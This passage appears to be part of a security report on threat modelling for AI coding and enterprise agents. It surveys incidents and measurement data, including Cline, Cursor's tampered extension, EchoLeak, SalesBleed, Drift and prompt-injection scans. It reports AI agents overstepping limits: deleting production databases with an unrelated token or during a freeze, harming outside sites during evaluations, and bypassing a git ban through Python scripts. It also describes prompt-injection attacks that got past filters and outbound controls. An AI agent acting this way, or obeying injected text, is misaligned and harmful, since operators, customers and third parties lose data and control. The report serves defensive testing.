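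Cline calls the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged. That seems generous, since OpenClaw is designed to run commands and few people would want it installed without their knowledge. The damage was limited mainly because the person who held the token did no more with it, but they could have used it to deliver any code to people who updated.

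Cline's repairs were mostly deterministic controls. It removed the AI sorting jobs and said that any future ones would be read-only, with no shell access. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use caches. Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now has a signed record of the build that produced it. Staff must test that an old credential no longer works instead of relying on a dashboard. Any test plan should include this check, because the attacker used Cline's token eight days after Cline had removed the vulnerable agent.

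*GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in build systems, assumes an attacker with similar access, who can post an issue or propose a change but cannot alter the main code or read secrets. *GitInject* notes that the most advanced models increasingly resist hostile text in these posts, and coding agents had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition. Even so, a public issue page lets strangers try many times, and one success may be enough to steal a credential. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run blocks the attack only if the maintainer refuses, because approval does not make the run less vulnerable.

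### A tampered extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)* explains that the extension collected details about the user and computer, then tried to set up lasting remote access. On most machines, remote login failed because it required administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key and started programs that could keep running after the extension was removed. Up to 5,000 users may have received a malicious copy in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

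Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training. A few still contained credentials. The attacker used those to enter other services that Cursor relied on and found more credentials there, including one that gave access to the marketplace.

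A coding agent's threat model should therefore treat session records as a protected asset. They can contain anything the agent read or printed, including a key the developer has forgotten. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had such keys in the copied records, but those keys let the attacker extend the attack much further. The attack didn't require manipulating a model, so prompt injection rates don't measure this risk.

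The attacker put malicious copies of the extension directly into Cursor's cache, so they never appeared in Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Checking the extension in Open VSX would therefore not have stopped the attack. A security test should compare the copy that reaches the developer with the one the publisher released.

Cursor cut off Fireworks' access, replaced its own credentials, rebuilt the marketplace and began scanning more of its internal data for secrets. Where possible, it also had its service providers accept its credentials only from certain networks, which makes a stolen key less useful. It advised affected users to replace every credential their machines could reach. The first notice listed one malicious version of the extension, but the update two weeks later listed two, so companies that had searched only for the first may have missed infected machines.

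### The OpenClaw analysis

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026), a wider analysis of one agent, covers three possible attackers: someone who plants content for the agent to read, someone who distributes a malicious add-on or compromises a tool, and a user of a shared system who tries to break into other users' areas. In its threat model, none of them can see inside the language model or bypass the host's authentication.

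The researchers trust the agent's core software, the hardware, the operating system, the model and the service that runs it. They leave out attacks that corrupt the model, overload the network or deceive people through other channels.

Trusting OpenClaw's core software is a big assumption. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the core and its plugins is partly ambiguous. Plugins run with the central gateway's privileges, so a malicious plugin may start on the trusted side of the boundary.

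The analysis sorts threats by five stages of the agent's work. "Inference" is the stage when the agent reasons about its input and memory.

| Stage | Main threats | What happened in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Malicious add-ons, leaked keys, unsafe settings | A poisoned add-on answered a harmless request with the attacker's output |
| Input | Indirect prompt injection, hostile files, theft of hidden instructions | Text on a web page replaced the user's task |
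| Inference | False memories, gradual drift from the task | A planted rule made the agent refuse a harmless request in later sessions |
| Decision | Hijacked goals, unsafe choice of tools | A request for a security check led to firewall changes that made the system inaccessible |
| Execution | Harmful commands, data theft, spread to other systems | Steps that looked harmless separately used up the machine's resources |

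In the firewall case, the agent locked people out of the system through a series of tool calls that each seemed reasonable on its own, with no attacker involved.

Sorting threats by stage helps testers see why a defence may come too late. Filtering new messages does little if the agent loaded a malicious add-on at start-up, and sandboxing commands does not remove a false memory the agent has already stored. Deng and colleagues argue that checking an add-on before installation will not catch one that becomes malicious in a later update. Many injection filters judge one message at a time, so an attacker may get past them by spreading instructions over several messages.

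The paper proposes a layer of defence for each stage and evaluates the layers with a table of which ones should stop each of 15 threats, without testing them experimentally. The table gives no attack success rates and doesn't measure how the defences would affect ordinary tasks, so it can help find gaps in a design but isn't evidence that the design works. Ten of the threats, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, have only one layer against them, which fits poorly with the paper's argument for overlapping defences. If the input filter misses an injection, no other layer is meant to stop the injection itself, although limits on execution may still reduce the damage.

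### A deleted production database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software company PocketOS, with no attacker involved. Ticong (2026) reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. Crane said a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups. The loss affected rental businesses.

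The token made the deletion possible because it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version of events. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but its set-up process didn't make the choice clear. A project token might not have saved the data, since it could still have covered the live database. The agent needed a token that excluded the live environment.

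Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway recovered the data from separate copies it kept for disasters. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion and added a delay to the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility.

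A sandbox on the developer's machine might not have prevented this. If it let the agent read the file containing the token and contact Railway, the agent could still have sent a valid request that destroyed data outside the sandbox. Railway recommends that agents instead use its hosted tool server, which has short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The delay on deletion is more reassuring because it helps whether the request came from an attacker or from a mistake by an agent or engineer.

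Telling an agent not to change anything is an even weaker safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze". It wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent evidently still had permission to make changes during the freeze.

### Test environments and third parties

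Agents under test can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A threat model for a test should therefore treat the test environment and its credentials, network connections and scoring system as assets. It should also include any third party the agent could reach, even if the operator's own data are safe.

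### Scenarios and controls for local and cloud agents

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives a realistic starting point for testing local coding agents. In its scenario, a developer with no special knowledge of security lets the agent act without restrictions on one machine. Hostile material reaches the agent through web pages, repository files and third-party add-ons. The study treats six of the ten risks in OWASP's list for agentic applications as relevant to this setting, but its method could test only five of them.

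The reported cases add some less obvious scenarios: a project whose settings run commands, a trusted extension that becomes malicious in an update, and a forgotten token that the agent finds while doing something else. Tests of the forgotten token scenario should include a run with no hostile text.

Vyskočil and colleagues recommend letting a local agent work freely inside a container isolated from the rest of the developer's machine. They treat the model, any instructions it picks up and the code it writes as untrusted. Credentials must stay outside the container, including the key the agent needs to use its own model, because an agent that can read the key can leak it. Their approach assumes that the container and the host are secure, so testers need to check separately whether an agent can break out.

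They are sceptical about the usual alternatives. They expect most developers who must approve every command to end up allowing everything. Lists of banned commands fail because an agent can often get the same result another way. In reported cases, agents barred from using `git` performed the same operations through a Python script. The AGATE experiments raised the same concern about blocking only one method.

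A cloud agent usually runs apart from the developer's laptop, so adding a container protects less than it would for a local agent. The more important questions are who can give the agent work and which credentials it holds. Tests should cover a stranger's post on a public issue page, a low-privilege job that shares files with a more privileged one, another customer on the same system, and a valid token that reaches live data.

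The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards. This would have reduced the risk from long-lived tokens at both Cline and PocketOS. The practice is harder to apply to recurring jobs, which need the same access every day and may have no one present to grant it.

| | Local coding agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets to check first | The developer's files and saved logins | Publishing credentials, live services and customer data |
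| Main channels for hostile material | Projects, web pages, extensions | Public issues, proposed code changes, shared caches |
| Most useful limits | A container without the developer's credentials | Narrow, short-lived credentials and a delay on deletion |
| Human review | A few important commands during the session | The finished change before release |

The two settings overlap when a local agent holds a cloud token, as one did at PocketOS. Such an agent needs the controls in both columns, because a container protects the laptop, but the token's permissions determine what the agent can do to the live service.

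Human review also protects different assets in the two settings. A developer watching a local agent can stop a dangerous command before it runs. A person reviewing a cloud agent's proposed code change can keep bad code out of the product, but cannot undo a command the agent has already run on a live service.

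## Reported attacks and failures in enterprise agents

An enterprise agent may work for hundreds of employees with different permissions. When it opens a salary record, it may use the requesting employee's access, its own, or a combination of the two. The organisation chooses between these when it sets up the agent, and the choice affects how far an attack can spread and whose name appears in the audit log.

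### Whose authority the agent uses

Some workplace assistants use the access of the employee they are helping. A hijacked agent can then reach only what that employee can reach, which may be much more for a finance director than for a new recruit. But according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), if an agent uses a person's credential, nobody can tell from any later log which of them acted. An employee could be blamed for a payment the agent made after being hijacked by a stranger's email, or could make a fraudulent payment and blame the agent.

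An organisation can give an agent a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and has its own permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that developers often leave the credentials for these accounts in configuration files and give the accounts permanent permissions that nobody reviews. It describes agents as riskier than other software with service accounts because they choose their actions from inputs the developer never saw and can delegate work to other agents.

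When an agent runs under a service account, even the most junior employee may be able to reach everything the agent can open. Confused deputy problems usually arise in this setting, and they often harm the people whose records the agent holds rather than the person using it. The log identifies the agent but may not show who made the request.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an "on-behalf-of" token, which names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that acts on it. A service that receives this token can check both sets of permissions. A junior employee then cannot get extra access by going through a more powerful agent, and an agent hijacked while working for a director is still limited to its own permissions.

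| Authority | What a hijacked agent can reach | Whom the log identifies |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own access | Whatever that employee can reach | The employee |
| A service account | Whatever the agent can reach, whoever is asking | The agent |
| A token naming both | Only what both may reach, if the service checks both | The employee and the agent |

A token that names both the employee and the agent does not prove that the employee wanted a particular action. If a hostile email makes the agent send out a file, the log will correctly record that the agent was acting for the employee, even though the employee never asked it to send the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore proposes a token that also specifies the task, the permitted tools, the outbound destinations, a budget and an expiry time. A token for summarising support tickets could then exclude sending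 files.

Detailed tokens are hard to use across products. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, without a standard framework, platforms issue, delegate and revoke credentials in incompatible ways. A company with agents from several suppliers may struggle to compile a single record of who authorised what.

### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, chats and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee.

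The entry channel was an email to an employee that contained hidden instructions, and the protected asset was the internal information that Copilot could read for that employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the hidden instructions and leak internal data to the attacker. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but it still depended on the employee using Copilot.

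The attack crossed the trust boundary between outside messages and internal information. Copilot needed only files that the employee could already open, so checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the leak. The attack also got past three other Microsoft safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a limit on the sites from which Copilot's page could load content. The link filter and the site limit were deterministic, but they did not cover every route by which data could leave.

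Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published its notice in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and users did not need to act. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, labels Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so customers had nothing to install and depended entirely on Microsoft during the roughly four months between the report and the fix.

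Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in use. That wording could mislead readers, because the evidence is a demonstration by researchers and there is no known victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

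Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside messages from internal documents in the prompt. They write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding these messages is safer, but it prevents the assistant from summarising a customer's emailed complaint.

*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported in June on a flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after one click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks found by Cato AI Labs, again using email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. A documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed to stop it.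 Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The zero-click attacks all exploited the fact that one model reads both strangers' email and internal documents.

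A company's own monitoring may also miss such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from the service's side, so neither the user's browser nor the company's device monitoring would necessarily have recorded it. To detect leaks like this, an organisation that uses a hosted agent needs the provider's records as well as its own. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

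### A sales agent that reads a public form

In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for sales and customer-service agents. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that a stranger could submit hidden instructions through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce web form that saves potential customers' details directly to a company's customer database. An agent that later processed the record could follow the instructions and send the attacker other customer data, such as company names and deal sizes.

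The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click anything. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August by closing a gap in the control that stops agents from sending data to untrusted web addresses. The agents still have to read what strangers write in the forms, so customers depend heavily on that control.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, a flaw Noma Security found in Agentforce a year earlier that could be exploited through the same kind of public form. Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses, the same control it later strengthened, and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) summarises flaws involving public forms that Capsule Security found in both Agentforce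 and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies patched them.

The agent's query tool determined how much data an attacker could take through SalesBleed. Zenity's researchers requested company names and deal sizes in their demonstration, but noted that they could have requested anything the tool could reach, including accounts and contacts. An agent that sorts new leads probably doesn't need the deal sizes of existing customers. Removing that access would have protected those records even if the outbound control had failed.

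Salesforce also uses human confirmation to protect against prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* list changes from August 2025 that require confirmation before standard agent actions such as resetting a password, cancelling an order or updating a customer's contact details. This helps prevent account takeovers, which may be possible once an attacker has changed the contact details. It would not necessarily stop a leak like SalesBleed, in which the agent looks up records and changes nothing. It also doesn't help when the person asked to confirm is a dishonest customer trying to change someone else's order.

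### Tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier

Salesloft's Drift provides AI chatbots for corporate websites. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce databases through OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another with a token instead of a password. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft to export large amounts of data from those databases. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

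Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the Salesforce data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. A customer database can therefore expose other systems if staff have put passwords or keys in it, for example in support cases.

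Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the thefts six days later. Customers who had only reconnected Drift would not have known to check for missing data or to replace keys stored in their records. On 28 August, Google added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

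The attacker used the tokens directly, so the Drift language model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. Salesforce and Google said the thefts did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The platform's permission checks would have accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes further thefts of this kind through the suppliers Gainsight and Klue, and attributes the campaign to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The group also gained valid access without breaking into a supplier, by tricking Salesforce users into authorising a malicious application. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the victims of the Klue breach in June 2026 included security companies.

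SalesBleed and the Drift thefts both exposed Salesforce customer records, but they call for different tests and repairs.

| | SalesBleed | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled | Text that the agent read | Tokens that identified the service |
| Part played by the language model | It followed the attacker's instructions | None in the exports |
| Limit on what the attacker could reach | The agent's query tool | The permissions attached to each token |
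| Main repair | Closing the route for outbound data | Revoking the tokens |
| Evidence of harm | A demonstration by researchers | Data theft from many organisations |

Replacing tokens would not stop an attack like SalesBleed, because the agent would read the same hostile record with its new token. Filtering text would not have stopped the Drift thefts. Larsen and colleagues published the network addresses and software names the attacker used so that customers could search their logs. Limiting where a token works can help against theft, since a thief usually connects from somewhere else, but a hijacked agent would pass that check because it sends its requests from the usual place.

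Narrow permissions limit both what an agent can retrieve for a stranger and what a thief can export with the agent's token.

### Memory, shared agents and tenants

An agent with persistent memory can carry a stranger's false statement from one session to another. If several employees share one memory, a statement saved during one employee's session can affect another's work. The same can happen between tenants (separate customer organisations using one supplier's system) if the supplier doesn't keep their data apart.

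Shared memory can also leak information without an attack. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent saves the summary in shared memory. A colleague who cannot open the contract might still learn its terms by asking the agent about the supplier. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* counts an agent's memory among the user's private resources, alongside files and cloud drives, so memory needs access rules too.

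Withdrawing access is difficult when people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which access to a shared agent continues as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This makes sense for an employee who leaves one of two projects that use the same agent. However, the agent may still remember documents from the project the employee left, so the organisation also has to restrict or delete those memories.

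The memory-poisoning experiments show that one user can plant false records that change the answers another user receives, but they were not incidents in a company. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak between users in which an assistant called Muse, during testing, gave a user strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing. Such leaks can come from memory, but an agent could also look up the wrong account or receive another user's data from a faulty tool. A tester therefore needs to trace the data to its source before recommending a repair.

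Drift is a clearer case of harm spreading across tenants, although it did not involve the agent's memory. Salesloft held tokens for many customers, so a compromise there exposed hundreds of companies. Separating customers' conversations would not have been enough without also protecting their tokens.

### Controls for enterprise assets

Giving each agent a separate identity makes it easier to trace and stop an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. With separate keys, an organisation can shut down only the agent under attack. If ten agents share a key, revoking it stops all ten, which may make the organisation reluctant to act quickly.

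An agent with its own identity must still be traceable to someone responsible. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes workload identity, which identifies the running program that made a request, from delegated authority, which can be traced to a person or organisation. An investigator would need both kinds of information to find out which agent approved a payment and on whose behalf.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends identity documents that are valid for minutes. The attacker in the Drift breach was active for at least ten days, but had also stolen refresh tokens, which a service uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little unless the refresh tokens had also expired or stopped working outside Drift.

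Enterprise agents, like isolated coding agents, can work without holding credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials for other services. A prompt injection may still make the agent misuse the access it has through the intermediary. The intermediary also becomes an attractive target, as Salesloft did, so it needs stronger protection than the agents it serves.

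Permission checks at each call protect records and payments from outdated or overly broad approvals. The agencies recommend a central policy service for these checks. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, the important details are usually the amount, the recipient or the type of record. For example, a check could let an agent that handles sales leads access the new lead but not search existing customers.

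Limits on outbound data protect confidentiality when the agent has already read hostile content. The agencies recommend human approval for outbound network connections where a mistake would be serious, and data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving the organisation. The repeated flaws in Copilot and Agentforce are a good reason not to rely on these limits alone, and giving the agent access to less data is more dependable.

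Logs need protection too. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* criticises conventional logs because the party whose behaviour is in question also writes and stores them. The agencies advise against letting agents write to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete logs. The Drift attacker deleted records of its export jobs, but customers could still use the main logs to investigate.

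### Scenarios for an enterprise test

The agencies recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before it goes into production. Their guidance and the reported cases suggest these for an enterprise agent:

- A stranger's email, form or support ticket contains hostile instructions, and the agent that reads it also has access to internal records.
- An attacker steals an agent's key or token and uses it without the agent.
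- A compromised outside component relies on a permission that the system checked only at start-up.
- An attacker who controls one agent tries to reach its neighbours, such as those that handle billing and refunds.
- An agent gives one user or tenant information that belongs to another.

The agencies also recommend testing how the organisation responds to a compromised agent. In a case like Drift, staff would have to revoke the tokens, work out which records the attacker had copied and replace any credentials found in them.

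Threat models for enterprise agents should include a legitimate employee with few privileges as a possible attacker. The employee has a valid login and can use the agent for work, so there may be no stolen credential or hostile document for a defence to detect. One example is an insider who had an update agent clear the firewall logs.

The tester needs an ordinary employee's account for this scenario, because an administrator is allowed to do many of the same things without the agent. If the employee can read a record or change a setting only through the agent, the tester should find out whether the organisation intended this.

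## Monitoring data and surveys of deployed agents

A company deciding which attacks to test first will want to know how often each one happens, which it can't learn from case reports. The public evidence on frequency comes from website scans, security vendors' alarm counts, and surveys of organisations, none of which directly counts successful attacks on agents.

### OWASP's ranking and the incident record

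On 4 August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first for the third year running. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

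That may be true, but it would explain any low count, so it needs separate evidence that teams are blocking many attacks. How people record incidents may also matter. If a hostile email makes an agent leak customer records, someone may file the incident under disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list. For that risk, the experts' view and the incident record agree closely.

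This is the first edition to compare the experts' ranking with a large set of incident data. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says the ranking and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means a system can do damage because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the deleted database at PocketOS illustrates the problem well.

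The list covers every kind of language-model application, including chatbots without tools, so a risk's rank doesn't show how common it is in any one deployment setting.

### Injected instructions on the public web

The most detailed count of prompt injections on websites comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They then grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection.

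Common Crawl contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Fewer than half of the original matches were real injections. Searches of two other services, which scan for computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the apparent purposes of these injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes.

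| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal information | 13 | 0.08% |

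The first row includes 157 attempts to run commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables. Together with the attempts to steal information, they make up at most 1.1% of the total. Nine of the 13 attempts to steal information targeted only the system's hidden instructions. The share of potentially harmful injections rises to about 11% if it includes promotion, which can lead a user to buy the wrong product or an employer to interview the wrong person.

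Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, often apparently to keep AI systems from copying their content. Comments and other contributions by visitors accounted for only 1.8%, although tests of browser agents commonly use this channel. About half of all the injections were in response headers, which accompany a page but do not appear on screen, so an agent that works from screenshots would not see them.

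Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four formats, asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. With the raw page data, models followed the injection in only 0.2% of runs, but this is weak evidence of resistance because about a quarter of the runs failed with an error, often because the page was too long for the model. The models had no tools to misuse, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would have deleted or sent anything.

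### A rise without a count

Google scanned several editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent behind them, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or destroy files, and these were mostly crude.

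Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects more attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. That forecast is reasonable, but Google's scan is only evidence of a small increase from an unknown starting point.

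Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with a report by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites suggested organised tools, but Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, many of them defensive. Site owners may instead be copying wording they have seen elsewhere.

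### Code repositories and cloud services

Hidden instructions are even less reliable as a sign of attack in code repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which describes itself as the first measurement of prompt injection on a code-hosting platform, examined GitHub and found that projects most often used hidden text addressed to AI to direct their own agents. A detector that treated all such text as hostile would flag a lot of ordinary work.

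The evidence on exposed credentials is better. Claude Code saves the commands a developer approves in a local settings file, and those commands sometimes contain login details. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) examined about 46,500 published code packages and found that developers had accidentally included this file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files, or roughly 33, contained credentials that still worked. These figures don't measure attempted attacks, and the credentials were exposed without anyone attacking the agent.

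For cloud services, Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts found on the company's own platform in March that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead its detection systems. The asset at risk was Cloudflare's decision about whether a script was safe, and an attacker who changed that decision could keep malicious code running. Check Point also cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which recorded about 91,000 attack sessions probing language-model deployments in one quarter. This count indicates interest in exposed servers but does not measure how many attackers got in.

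### The fivefold rise reported by Check Point

Reports of a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injection trace back to the same July 2026 Check Point report. In May, Check Point's monitoring flagged long malicious inputs at about five times the March rate, and the rate was approaching 1% of observed prompts. The rate for short inputs stayed broadly stable.

Check Point inferred from the length of the long inputs that they were indirect injections, because hostile text in documents and web pages tends to arrive with a lot of other material. It did not identify them as such directly. The report describes the pattern as "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat. The headline on the company's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), presents this as "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

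Check Point, the source of these data, sells AI security products. It does not report how many customers or prompts the rise is based on, or the detector's error rate. More attacks could explain the increase, but so could a change to the detector or a few new customers. Check Point notes that agents were also processing more long documents, which give a detector more opportunities for false alarms. A buyer could reasonably take the rise as a reason to test for indirect injection, but not as an estimate of how many agents attackers have hijacked.

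### What agent developers disclose

Public records can also be thin because developers publish little. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026) surveys public information about 30 widely used agents. It groups them into chat, browser and enterprise agents, with no separate group for developer tools, although it includes Codex and Claude Code.

According to the AI Agent Index, five of the 30 agents had published some results from internal safety tests, and seven had some information available about testing by third parties. Fewer may have published tests against attackers, since safety testing also covers other subjects. Only four agents had a system card of their own.

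The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that known security incidents or concerns were public for only five of the 30 agents, and prompt injection vulnerabilities for two of those five. The other 25 may also have had incidents that were not made public. Leon Staufer, the lead author, criticises developers for documenting the language model but saying little about the agent built on it.

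Without published test results, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent has few known incidents because it is secure or because nobody has looked closely. A developer that has not published results may still have run the tests, and some companies have published more since the Index appeared.

### Two surveys and two meanings of "incident"

Surveys suggest that incidents are much more common than the public record shows. The email security company IRONSCALES (2026) announced in October that 77% of organisations had experienced security incidents related to AI agents in the past year. The research firm Censuswide had surveyed 501 US IT and security professionals between 9 and 17 September, all of them middle managers or above at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees.

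According to *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026), the 77% are respondents who said that an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, and 57% of all respondents had a confirmed case. When Hinton asked, Eyal Benishti, the chief executive of IRONSCALES, said that an AI tool summarising a phishing email would count even if nobody acted on the summary. By that definition, an accurate summary of a phishing email can be an incident.

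Of the 384 companies reporting an incident, 42% said an agent had summarised or acted on a malicious email, the most common type. The second most common, at 41%, was an attacker using an AI tool in a phishing attempt, which need not involve the company's own agent. Among more serious outcomes, about a third of the 384 said an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said one had wrongly triggered a payment, ticket, workflow or system change. Each is about one in four of all 501 respondents, including suspected cases.

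The one-in-four figure is more useful for a threat model than the 77% figure, but it still groups misdirected support tickets with fraudulent payments. IRONSCALES has no data on financial losses or account takeovers, and it sells the kind of product its report recommends first. The survey's questions about access are more clearly defined. Among companies using agents, 67% gave them access to ticketing systems, 49% to email and messaging, and 30% to finance or payment systems. Only 19% limited them to the public web.

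Economist Enterprise (2026), in a study supported by the data security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business respondents worldwide and reported that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". Disruption could include an agent that stopped working or made a costly mistake, so the figure is weak evidence of how common attacks are. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap between 77% and 98% does not show that incidents are more common outside the United States, or that they became less common between June and October.

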